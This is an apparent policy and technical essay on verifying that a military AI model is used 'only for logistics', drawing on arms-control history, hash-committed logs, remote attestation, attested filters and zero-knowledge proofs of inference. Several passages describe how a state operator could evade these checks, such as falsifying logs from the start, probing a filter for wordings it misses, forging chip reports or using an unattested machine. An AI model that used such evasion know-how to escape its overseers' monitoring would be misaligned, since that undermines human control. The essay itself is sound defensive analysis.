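Supporters of verification can point to the visits of January 1991. The Soviet hosts had had time to clean up and rehearse their answers, but the visitors still found chambers for testing explosive aerosols and far more capacity than the declared vaccine work needed. At one institute, a staff member let slip that they worked with smallpox virus, which only two other laboratories should have held under international agreement. The team left convinced that the programme was offensive. If a few days with unfriendly hosts could reveal that much, regular inspections from 1975 would at least have forced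 the Soviet Union to run a smaller and more expensive programme.

Iraq denied for years that it had made biological weapons. UN inspectors compared records of Iraq's imports of bacterial growth medium with the amount its hospitals could use, and found some 17 tonnes unaccounted for. In July 1995 Iraq admitted to a production programme.

The opposing view is that inspections would have given false comfort. The 1991 team knew where to go and what to ask because Pasechnik, a defector, had told the British. Without a defector, inspectors would have had only a list of declared vaccine institutes, each with real vaccines to show. Iraq's case also supports this view. When inspectors visited the Al Hakam plant in 1991, Iraq told them it made animal feed. They took about four years to establish that it had been Iraq's main factory for anthrax and botulinum toxin.

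Some invented numbers show how routine visits can give false comfort. Suppose an honest state passes a visit 95 times in 100 and a well-prepared cheat passes 80 times in 100. The honest state is then only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as the cheat, so a pass moves even odds to a 54 per cent chance of honesty. If governments wrongly believe a cheat would pass only 10 times in 100, they will think an honest state is 9.5 times as likely to pass, and the same result will make them 90 per cent sure the state is honest. They might then cut their spending on intelligence, which would leave them worse off than with no visits at all.

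Each side tends to have a different kind of inspection in mind. Visits that followed up specific leads, with the right to return, had a good record against both the Soviet Union and Iraq, though they took time to produce results. Routine visits to declared sites probably would not have exposed Biopreparat on their own. The 2001 draft protocol included both kinds, but it would have given a state under suspicion considerable room to limit what investigators saw. The American complaint that the protocol could not reliably catch cheats was therefore reasonable, but members were not necessarily better off without it, since the annual returns expose even fewer.

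The convention may have done some good even without verification. CBW Events argues that biological weapons spread less widely than many observers feared, and that the convention played a major part in this. That is hard to test, because many states had no use for such weapons anyway and nobody knows how many would have built them without a ban. If the argument is right, the convention mainly restrained states that were never very tempted, and did not stop the state that most wanted to cheat.

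### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would break up while thousands of tactical nuclear weapons were scattered across its republics. These short-range weapons, such as artillery shells, mines and depth charges, are easy to lose because they are small and numerous. A treaty would have taken too long. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent nine years negotiating the one on long-range weapons that they signed that July.

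On 27 September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would scrap all its ground-launched tactical warheads, about 2,000 of them, and remove tactical weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to respond, and Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Neither side signed anything, exchanged data or accepted inspections.

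The results were larger than those of many treaties. The United States completed its withdrawals by the summer of 1992. Russia had brought the tactical warheads back from the other republics by May 1992, and those republics' governments could partly observe the transfer. Both states dismantled large numbers of warheads over the following years.

Russia's promises can be only partly checked, even in hindsight. Yeltsin promised to eliminate a third of the sea-based tactical warheads and half of those for air-defence missiles and aircraft, but Russia never published the starting numbers needed to check these fractions. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000 warheads. Cutting it by half would leave about 6,000 on the low estimate and 11,000 on the high one, so even an exact count of today's warheads would not show what share Russia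 had destroyed.

In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said that Russia had not fully kept its promises on ground-launched weapons. The Russian foreign ministry answered that Russia had made large reductions, and that the initiatives were statements of goodwill that created no obligations. American officials have repeated the charge since. In 2023 Russia announced that it was moving tactical warheads back into Belarus, after withdrawing them in 1992.

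The initiatives still achieved their main aim. The weapons that worried Bush most left the republics within months, when negotiators would still have been arguing over definitions. Both governments already wanted to get rid of many of these weapons. For the Americans, nuclear artillery made little sense after German reunification, and the Russians could no longer guard so many sites. Each announcement gave the other side political cover to do what it already favoured. This works without verification because neither side has much to gain by cheating.

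### Missiles aimed at the ocean

In January 1994 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed in Moscow that their countries would stop aiming long-range nuclear missiles at each other by 30 May. Crews removed the target coordinates from the guidance computers. If a missile needed a target at all times, as the American Minuteman III did, they aimed it at the open ocean.

Clinton told many audiences afterwards that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children, but he had no way to know. Target coordinates are data stored inside a sealed missile. They don't affect anything a satellite can photograph, and neither side let the other read them. In 1997 Congress debated an amendment that would have required the president to certify that Russia had kept the agreement, but his main evidence would have been Russia's word.

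Verifying the missiles' targets would not have helped much either. In the same year the nuclear analysts Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote that commanders could reload the coordinates within seconds, so an inspector who read a missile's computer could not have said reliably what it would contain a minute later. They added that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically return to its wartime target, which would remove the main safety benefit on the Russian side. An American missile launched by accident would have landed in the sea.

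Of the five promises, this one is most like the promise that "our model does only logistics". It concerns a computer setting that can be changed to the forbidden one with a few keystrokes, and the hardware looks the same either way.

### What separated the promises that held

| Case | Did each side want to comply anyway? | How fast could a state reverse the promise? | How did the truth emerge? |
|---|---|---|---|
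| Bismarck | Britain largely; Germany no | Slowly; a heavier ship takes years to build | Captured records |
| CIRUS | India wanted to keep the option of a bomb | Slowly at first, then quickly once it had the plutonium | India's own test |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The United States yes; the Soviet Union no | Quickly, in plants kept ready for war | An accident, defectors and a new government |
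| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Both, for the most part | Quickly for stored warheads, slowly for dismantled ones | Only in part; the dispute continues |
| Detargeting | Probably both, as it cost them almost nothing | Within seconds | It never did |

Whether the governments wanted to comply explains the outcomes best. When both wanted the agreed result, most of it happened without any checks, but a government that wanted what was forbidden went ahead with it. Five cases can't prove a rule, particularly since history books would not record a deception that succeeded completely. But they suggest that a verifier should study what the operator would gain from the forbidden use before studying the operator's declaration. A state that is at peace and trusts its human planners has less reason to let its logistics model select targets than a state that is losing a war, so the same declaration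 deserves more belief from it. That declaration may deserve less belief a year later if the state's circumstances have changed.

How quickly a promise can be reversed determines how long evidence about it stays valid. If Britain had weighed the Bismarck in 1940, the result would have held for the life of the ship. Evidence that a warhead has been dismantled also lasts, because rebuilding it takes a factory and leaves traces. For the promises that could be reversed quickly, one check would have been worth almost nothing by the next day. The American decision to destroy artillery shells was therefore a stronger assurance than the decision to put naval weapons in storage, although both removed the weapons from service on the day of the announcement.

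No declaration or agreed procedure exposed any of the violations in the table. Satellites did expose some other Soviet breaches, such as the radar at Krasnoyarsk, but that was a very large building in a prohibited location. The decisive evidence about purposes came from people: a director who defected, pathologists who kept their notes, and a president with no wish to defend his predecessors. It also came late, as Biopreparat had operated for about fifteen years before Pasechnik defected.

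A verifier of AI cannot count on a defector or an accident to expose a violation. Biopreparat had some 30,000 staff and produced one senior defector in fifteen years, or one in up to 450,000 person-years of work. A single case is very weak evidence for a rate, and people in freer countries talk more readily. Still, fifty officers misusing a logistics model would take 9,000 years to accumulate as many person-years, and they would have no fermenters to explain to inspectors and no spores that could leak.

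## What must a declaration say to be checkable?

A declaration is checkable if some possible evidence would show it to be false. "This model is used only for logistics" hardly meets that standard. If a neighbouring state learned that an artillery officer had an account, it could not show that the declaration was false, because the operator never defined logistics or said who does it.

### Rewriting "only logistics"

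The operator could replace its one sentence with seven narrower statements (the details are invented):

| Subject | What the operator declares | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, standing instructions and filters have these hashes | A signed report from a chip that is running a different file |
| Sites | The model runs on 64 chips at one named base, and no copy runs elsewhere | A copy on any other machine |
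| Users | Only the 220 staff of the supply command have accounts | A login by an artillery officer |
| Tools and data | The model can read stock lists, road maps, weather and repair records, but no reconnaissance reports | An answer containing facts that only reconnaissance could supply |
| Logging | The system records every request and answer and keeps them for two years | A known request that is missing from the log |
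| Approval | The head of supply and a military lawyer both sign every change | A change with only one signature |
| Notification | The operator tells its neighbour three days before any change | A change that nobody announced |

The statement about tools and data probably restricts the model most. But an officer could paste a reconnaissance report into a request, and only the log would show it. Keeping the logs for two years also matters, because if the operator deleted them after a month, a cheat would only have to avoid suspicion for that long.

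The operator should also have to give notice before every change. If it only reported its current settings on the first of each month, it could connect the reconnaissance database on the 2nd, disconnect it on the 29th and send a truthful report. If it must give notice first, connecting the database secretly is itself a breach. Urgent security repairs need an exception, which a cheat will try to use, so the operator should have to report these repairs within hours.

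The rewriting makes it possible to catch the operator in a lie, but this is still unlikely because most of the evidence in the right-hand column exists only inside the base.

These steps leave out the purpose itself. A supply officer with a valid account could ask which bridges can carry 60-ton vehicles, then tell a friend in the artillery over dinner. The claim "only for logistics" would then be false, even though all seven statements were still true. The operator could add a rule against passing answers to targeting staff. A forwarded message would prove a breach of that rule, but a conversation would leave no record.

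The original sentence also applies only to "this model", so the claim that no other system chooses the targets would need a separate declaration.

### Commitment by hash

The seven statements ask for details that the operator has good reason to hide. A list of 220 supply officers would be a gift to a foreign intelligence service. With a commitment by hash, the operator publishes only the fingerprint of the list, log or policy today. It can reveal the document later, and anyone can then check that it is the same one:

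c = H(r, m)

Here m is the document, r is a long random number that the operator keeps with it, H is the hash function, and c is the value the operator publishes. To open the commitment, the operator gives the verifier m and r, and the verifier recomputes c.

The random number prevents people from guessing the document's contents from its hash. If the document only lists which of 20 databases the model can read, there are about a million possible lists (2²⁰), and a laptop could hash them all in about a second and see which one matches. Adding a secret 256-bit random number makes that search infeasible.

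The operator can't swap the document afterwards either. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, finding two documents with the same hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need around ten trillion years.

For a long log, the operator can build a Merkle tree by hashing each entry with its own random number, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one value is left. If a day's log has 1,024 entries, the operator can later prove that one entry belongs to it by revealing that entry, its random number and ten hashes, while keeping the other 1,023 entries secret.

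Suppose the operator publishes the hash of its log at midnight on 14 March. In June the neighbour hears that the model helped a targeting unit draw up a list of bridges on 14 March. The operator takes the log to a facility that both sides trust, where software recomputes the hash and searches the entries without showing them to anyone. If an official deleted the request in May, the new hash will differ from the published one, revealing the tampering. If the hashes match, nobody has changed the log since that midnight.

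But the log may have been false when the operator wrote it. A technician might have switched off recording for ten minutes that afternoon, so the request was never logged. The hash will always match anyway, because a commitment shows only how old a document is, not whether it is true.

The commitment still helps when the operator lies, because the operator had to choose its lie that night, before it knew what evidence would turn up. Suppose the log shows the chips idle at 15:07, and a defector later brings a photograph of a screen with an answer from that minute. Without the commitment, the operator could have explained the photograph by producing a revised log with a harmless request at 15:07.

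How much a match should reassure the neighbour depends on when a cheat would falsify the log. If one cheat in four would tamper with it afterwards and the other three would falsify it from the start, cheats' logs will match 75 per cent of the time. Honest operators' logs always match, so the likelihood ratio is 1.33, and a match raises a 50 per cent chance of honesty to 57 per cent. A cheat that understands the scheme will always falsify the log from the start, which lowers the ratio to 1 unless the neighbour has other evidence to compare with the log.

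The operator could also publish two hashes, one of the true log and one of a doctored version, and later reveal whichever log helps its case. The agreement should therefore allow exactly one hash a day, published at a fixed hour. Each day's log should include the previous day's hash so that nobody can insert an extra day. The agreement should also treat a missing log as a breach, because the operator could otherwise hide a violation by claiming to have lost the log.

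### Declarations already in use

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a legal version of the declared purpose, called the "intended purpose". This is the use that a system's provider (roughly, its supplier) intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. If a company tells regulators that its software sorts job applications by date but advertises that it picks the best candidates, the advertisement counts as evidence of the intended purpose. A customer who gives a system a new purpose that makes it "high-risk" takes on the provider's legal duties.

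These high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and much police work. Providers must register most such systems in an EU database and describe their intended purpose, and public authorities must register their own use. The public can read most entries, but those on policing, migration and border control go into a closed section. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not require anyone to register a hash of the model, so a reader of the database can't tell whether the system has changed since it was registered.

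These duties have not started yet. They were due in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. (The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.)

The Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the logistics model even if the state belonged to the EU. If the army lent the model to a civilian relief agency, that use would fall under the Act. The exclusion thus depends on a claim about purpose, which the government concerned is best placed to make and which outsiders can't easily dispute.

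China's requirements depend mainly on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public on the mainland, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Such a company may have to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch, and regulators can examine its training data and algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of filed algorithms, with the company, the product and a brief statement of the product's main use. Anyone can compare that statement with what the product does, since the product is public.

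Zhao points out that this approach gets weaker when developers release model weights for anyone to download. Publishing weights may not clearly count as providing a service, and the developer can't recall the copies. An army's internal model has no public users, so these rules don't cover it.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Rival governments have agreed on much less. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

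Even the short U.S. and Chinese announcements differ, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House used "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese text has "AI". The White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026".

An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures because they are voluntary and have no verification or enforcement. Neither government has to declare any system, site or use.

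The channel may be achievable because it requires so little. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the two sides need not trust each other first, only accept that they share some vulnerabilities. Agreed contacts and categories of incident would help them establish facts early in a crisis. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), would start with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including some already public.

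A channel is useful only if someone answers it. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. On 17 November 2026, it was still not public who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

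After Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. That pledge is broader than the two countries' 2024 pledge about nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They have also not settled which operations the new pledge covers or how much human involvement is enough, so it is about as hard to contradict as "only logistics".

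The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. No report that it took place seems to have appeared by 1 December, so it is unclear whether the two governments met as planned. Relations had worsened in the meantime. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* describes new American limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and an official warning about doing business in China.

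The incident channel could support declarations if the two governments also used it to announce changes to particular military systems. Neither government has publicly proposed this.

### When an unproven declaration still has value

Later evidence can contradict a concrete declaration. An agreed duty to explain also allows a check, because failing to answer breaks the agreement. Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, a state can ask another about unusual troop movements and expect an answer within 48 hours. Ukraine made such a request to Russia on 11 February 2022 and got no answer. Russia invaded on 24 February. War on the Rocks argues that such departures from shared expectations can provide early warning. In this case, satellite images had already shown the troops, so Russia's silence probably added only a little warning.

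A declaration also binds subordinates if the government turns it into an order. Suppose the government is sincere, but a targeting unit wants to borrow the logistics model for an evening. The order gives the system's administrator a written reason to refuse, and the unit would need two senior officers to sign the change. This protects the neighbour against disobedience and drift, which may well be more common than a plot by senior leaders. It offers much less protection if the head of supply and the lawyer are part of the plot.

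A false declaration can also increase the penalty for a breach that is discovered. If p is the chance that a breach comes to light and L is the extra penalty for having lied about it, the declaration adds p × L to the expected penalty for cheating. With L = 50, it adds 20 when p is 40 per cent but only 1 when p is 2 per cent. A declaration therefore adds most where the verifier already has a fair chance of discovering a breach. Under the AI Act, a large company that gives authorities misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Between states, the penalty is mostly lost trust, which may not deter a state that expects a war soon.

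### Do declarations reward liars?

An operator that admits its model sometimes helps to choose targets will face protests and perhaps sanctions. One that falsely declares "logistics only" gets credit for its declaration, as the Soviet Union could for its annual returns under the Biological Weapons Convention. It also avoids telling its rival anything true about its armed forces, as the honest operator does. On this view, declarations lead to operators being punished for candour, and the world would be better off without them.

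This is a good objection to giving credit for the declaration itself. If the neighbour gives an unproven statement a likelihood ratio of about 1, the liar gains nothing by making it. The neighbour can withhold its trust and any concessions until evidence arrives.

Detail also makes a false declaration harder to maintain. A government can maintain a false claim of "logistics only" just by repeating it, but with the seven statements and a daily hash, it has to invent a log every night that is consistent with the number of users, the power the chips draw and anything its staff might later reveal.

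The reply is weaker in practice, because politicians like to announce successes and may treat a signed declaration as one. It also fails for statements that nothing could contradict, such as claims about what officers do with an answer after reading it. Lying about these carries no risk, however detailed the rest of the document is, so an operator should label them as pledges and the neighbour should give them no weight.

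Honest operators also need some protection. When a declaration makes seven statements about a system that changes every week, someone will eventually forget to report a new account, and the mistake will look like a lie. An agreement could excuse errors that the operator corrects within, say, ten days and before the neighbour asks about them. Without the second condition, a cheat could wait until it was about to be caught and then call the breach a clerical error.

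## What can technical attestation prove about a running system?

When the state with the logistics model publishes the model's hash, its neighbour still has to trust the state's claim that it is running that model. Remote attestation replaces that claim with a report signed by a chip. The report is only a few kilobytes long, and the operator can read it before sending it out, so the neighbour doesn't have to bring anything into the base.

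### From a key in a chip to a signed report

The procedure has five steps, and at each of them the neighbour has to trust somebody.

1. The built-in key. Each chip leaves the factory with its own secret signing key. The maker also issues a certificate, signed with the maker's root key, which confirms that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. The neighbour must trust the maker not to keep copies of the secret keys or certify fake chips.

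2. The measurement. When the machine starts, a small program fixed in the chip hashes the next piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on. The chip combines the hashes into one running value:

m_new = H(m_old, H(next piece))

Changing a single line of code anywhere in the chain changes the final value. The chain can include the model's weights, standing instructions and filters. The neighbour must trust whoever wrote the first program, because a flaw in that program could falsify everything after it.

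3. The challenge. The neighbour sends a long random number that it has never used before. Without this, the operator could save an honest report on Monday and send it again all week. Here the neighbour has to trust only its own random number generator.

4. The signed report. The chip signs the final measurement together with the challenge, and the neighbour checks the signature against the maker's certificate. It must trust that nobody has extracted the chip's key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss chips that attest to their own location, and warn that anyone with the key could fake the location. The same applies to a report about software.

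5. The comparison. The neighbour looks up the measurement in a list of approved software. Somebody must have read the source code and confirmed that it produces a program with that hash, and the neighbour must trust that person or do the work itself. The operator could let the neighbour read the software around the model and show it only a hash of the weights.

Once attestation works, each check takes almost no effort, so the neighbour can send a challenge every minute. Occasional checks would rarely catch a model that picks targets for ten minutes a day. A large model can take minutes to load, so an operator that restarted the machine with different software would probably miss several challenges. The agreement would need to limit outages, because otherwise the operator could blame missed challenges on the network.

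The measurement describes the software as it loaded, so if an attacker exploits a bug an hour later, the report looks the same. The report also shows only that some genuine chip is running the approved software, and the officers may be sending their requests to a different machine.

### Private Cloud Compute and similar services

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Each server has to present an attestation to the user's device, which can check the server's software against a public log, as Converge Digest describes. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove them undetected. To spy on one user with special software, Apple would have to publish that software first, or the user's phone would reject the server.

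The phone also encrypts each request so that only an attested server can read it, which prevents Apple from sending the request to a different machine. This works because the user wants the guarantee and the phone enforces it. Army officers, however, work for the operator and can use an unattested machine if their superiors provide one.

Apple set five requirements for the system. The servers must use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards ("stateless computation"). Technology, rather than company policy, must enforce the promises. Administrators must have no way to look inside a running server, even to repair it. An attacker must not be able to single out one user without attacking the whole system. Outsiders must be able to check that the servers run the published software.

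The first requirement is a use restriction because it limits what Apple may do with its users' data. Outsiders can check it because Apple turned it into properties of the software, such as having no storage for old requests. The requirement doesn't restrict what users ask for, so the attestation would be just as valid if someone used Private Cloud Compute to plan a burglary.

For about two years, every request ran on Apple's own chips in Apple-controlled data centres, according to InfoQ (2026). Outsiders could study the software but had to trust Apple about the hardware. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it would move some of the processing to Google's data centres (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). The servers there use Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip.

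Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company tries to avoid depending on any one of these suppliers. For components that could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two root keys from independent vendors, so a single dishonest vendor could not forge it. Apple also keeps an append-only register of all the Google hardware in the system, to make it harder to add an altered machine unnoticed. It promised to publish every program that runs on the servers and to give researchers access to live machines in a research mode. Google Cloud adds that the two companies wrote the host software as open source so that outsiders could inspect it. The full set of protections was due to arrive gradually over the summer of 2026, so early users had fewer of them.

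Suppliers may also want this protection for themselves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces a joint research paper on tools that would secure the company's model weights as well as its users' data.

### Attesting to a filter or a meter

Attestation identifies the software that is running, which can include a rule about how the model is used. Suppose the approved program on the base has three parts: the logistics model, a filter that refuses requests to select targets, and a meter that counts requests by category. Every request must pass through the filter to reach the model. If the neighbour has read this program and the chip attests to it, the neighbour knows that the filter examined every request that reached this copy of the model. At midnight the program could sign a summary, such as 3,100 requests about convoys, 1,250 about repairs, 600 about fuel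 and 50 refused.

Outsiders don't read individual requests, but even the totals can be sensitive. A sudden rise in convoy planning might reveal a planned offensive. The two states could agree to round the figures, or to report only whether refusals stayed below a certain number.

An operator that owns its weights can run another copy without the filter. A supplier can make this much harder for a customer by encrypting the weights and sending the decryption key only to a chip whose report shows that it is running the program with the filter. As long as the chip's protections hold, the customer can't use the weights any other way. Attested filters therefore work better between a supplier and its customer than between two rival states, at least when the rival being checked built its own model.

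The filter may also fail to recognise the forbidden use. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the officers send 5,000 requests a day, ten of them about targets, and that the filter misses 20 per cent of forbidden requests and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of permitted ones. Two targeting requests then get through every day. The meter shows about 58 refusals, compared with 50 for an honest operator, but an honest operator's count would vary by about seven through chance alone. Over a month the extra refusals would total about 240 and probably stand out if the normal rate were steady, but by then the officers would have noticed which wordings get through.

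The operator can find those wordings faster if it has a copy of the filter to practise on, so the neighbour would like to keep the filter's details secret. But a military operator is unlikely to run a rival's secret program on its logistics computer, because the program could search for unit positions. The two could ask a third party to write the filter, if there is one they both trust.

Attestation helps detect forbidden projects made up of innocent-looking requests, such as the interior ministry's five requests about the demonstrators. Connecting such requests requires a long record, which a filter in a trusted execution environment could keep sealed, even from the verifier, while releasing only its verdict. The filter would still miss whatever the ministry did outside the model.

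These methods cannot verify what people do with the answers. Even a perfect filter should allow the officer's question about bridges for supply trucks, and the signed summary will correctly count it under convoys, no matter who later receives the list of bridges.

### Audits inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment can also host a test of how often a filter or a model gets things wrong. The operator supplies its model and the auditor supplies the questions, both encrypted. The environment runs the test and releases only the score and the hashes of the model, the questions and the test program. The auditor never sees the model, and the operator can't train the model to pass the test because it never sees the questions.

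*Attestable Audits* (2025) reports a working version. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three AI safety benchmarks on ordinary processor cores inside a protected area, and compared this with running the same model on a rented GPU. The protected version cost 21.7 times as much and was 100 times slower. A one-hour test that costs 89 cents on the GPU would take about four days and cost roughly 19 dollars in the protected version.

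That is not much for an audit that might run once per model version. Memory was the harder limit, and it forced the researchers to use small models or versions compressed to fewer bits per number. Most of the slowdown came from running without a GPU. The researchers expected larger machines to reduce the overhead by a factor of two to five. Some newer GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, also have their own protected modes.

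An audit applies to a deployed system only if the auditor tested that same system. Attestation can show this when the hash recorded in the audit matches the hash in the current attestation report. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, says that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

The neighbour could use such an audit to test the filter on the base with 300 targeting requests that the operator has never seen. If the filter stopped all of them, the neighbour could be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of requests of that kind, since a filter with a higher miss rate would let at least one through in about 95 of every 100 audits like this. The result applies only to requests similar to those tested. The neighbour's analysts would write requests as they imagine targeting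 officers do, but officers who wanted to cheat would write something else. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that the science of evaluating AI is at an early stage, so many important properties of a model may remain impossible to verify even with perfect hardware.

### Whose chip?

Everything so far assumes that both sides trust the chip. The maker holds the root key, and anyone with that key can certify a fake chip that signs whatever its owner wants. The neighbour would have little reason to believe the reports if the logistics model ran on chips from a state-backed chipmaker in the operator's country, while the operator would worry about a back door if the chips were the neighbour's. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any, which is hard for outsiders to verify.

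Baker and colleagues think chip security features could be the most precise way to check claims about computing, but they list untrusted suppliers among the most severe problems with these features. They propose open designs for a chip's security parts, so that both sides could study them. Someone would then have to scan samples of the finished chips to check that they match the design, which is an unsolved research problem. Existing chips that fail the check might need replacing.

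Apple's use of two independent vendors suggests another arrangement. The machine on the base could contain one security chip from each country, and the neighbour would accept a report only if both chips had signed it. The neighbour would be safe from a forged report as long as its own chip was not compromised. But the operator would have to let a foreign chip into its military computer, and a chip that can verify the software may also be able to spy on it. A very simple chip that receives only hashes would reduce that danger, though it would depend on other parts of the machine to compute the hashes correctly. Apple's vendors are all American, so its own system would not reassure China.

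Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated protections of this kind. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's statement of what the H100 protects against excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion is fairly reasonable for a commercial cloud, where the customer fears a curious administrator or a hacker and the data centre has guards. In the logistics case, however, the party that might cheat owns the building and employs the guards. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips would withstand a well-resourced state.

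The likelihood ratio of a valid report therefore depends on who the operator is. Suppose an honest operator always produces a valid report. If one cheating company in fifty could forge one, the ratio is 50, and even odds become a 98 per cent chance of honesty. If half of all cheating states could forge one, the ratio is only 2 and the chance is 67 per cent. (Both figures are invented, and they ignore cheats who simply use another machine.)

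### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof does not require a common chip. The operator publishes a commitment to its weights and runs the model. It then computes a proof that the committed model produced a particular reply to a particular request. The neighbour checks the proof on its own computer and learns nothing about the weights.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main ingredients. The operator first writes the model's arithmetic as equations between whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime. Most of these equations are long sums, because multiplying matrices consists of multiplying and adding. The neighbour can check a long sum without adding it up, using a method known as sumcheck. For a sum of four terms, the operator claims that

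g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = v

The operator sends the polynomial h(X) = g(X,0) + g(X,1). The neighbour checks that h(0) + h(1) = v and picks a random number r. The operator must then show that h(r) = g(r,0) + g(r,1), a sum of only two terms. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. If v is false, the operator has to send a false h to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, and there can be more than 10³⁷ possible values of r, so the false polynomial will almost certainly fail a later check.

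At the end, the neighbour needs a single value of g, which the operator proves from its commitments. For steps that are awkward to write as sums, the operator proves that every input-output pair it used is in a table of permitted pairs. In practice, a hash of the earlier messages supplies the random numbers, so the operator can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it years later.

The time needed to prove a model's computation has fallen quickly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) with a model of 13 billion parameters. FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, proves about 110 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite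 comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve is therefore more than 5,000 times as fast as VerInf, if the hardware was comparable.

Later that month Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, published times for three models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table compares them with FlashProve, for which Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the overhead:

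| System and model | Work proved | Time on one GPU | Multiple of ordinary inference | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 50 | No |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 41 | No |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 122 s | 53 | No |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 85 s | 17 | No |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 72 to 94 | Yes |

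The multiples are not directly comparable. Solberg measured Sable against his own software for running the model. Compared with a faster commercial format, Sable's multiple would be about 90 instead of 50. The multiple for Qwen3-30B-A3B is low partly because ordinary inference was slow, and it would be 41 if compared with only the time taken to read the prompt. The developers of both systems took these measurements themselves, but they have published the code. Attestable, a company that reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model, has not published its code.

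For a small system, the computation that proofs require is no longer the main obstacle. If the base handled 5,000 requests a day of 1,024 tokens each, one H100 could prove all of them at FlashProve's speed in about 13 hours. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and the neighbour could check it in about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor.

The restrictions are more serious. A proof needs exact whole numbers, but ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests run together. The operator therefore has to switch to an integer version of its model for daily work. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer version's first choice at every token. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original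 86 per cent of the time. It scored only slightly lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 81.8 per cent compared with the original's 83.2.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which is short for a convoy plan with its stock lists. In the main benchmark, each proof checked only one token of the reply. An option checks every token, but to a looser standard, and a reply the operator has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. The mathematical guarantees cover the protocol and a slow reference checker, while the fast programs have only passed tests. Anthropic calls the system a research prototype and has announced no plan to use it in its commercial services.

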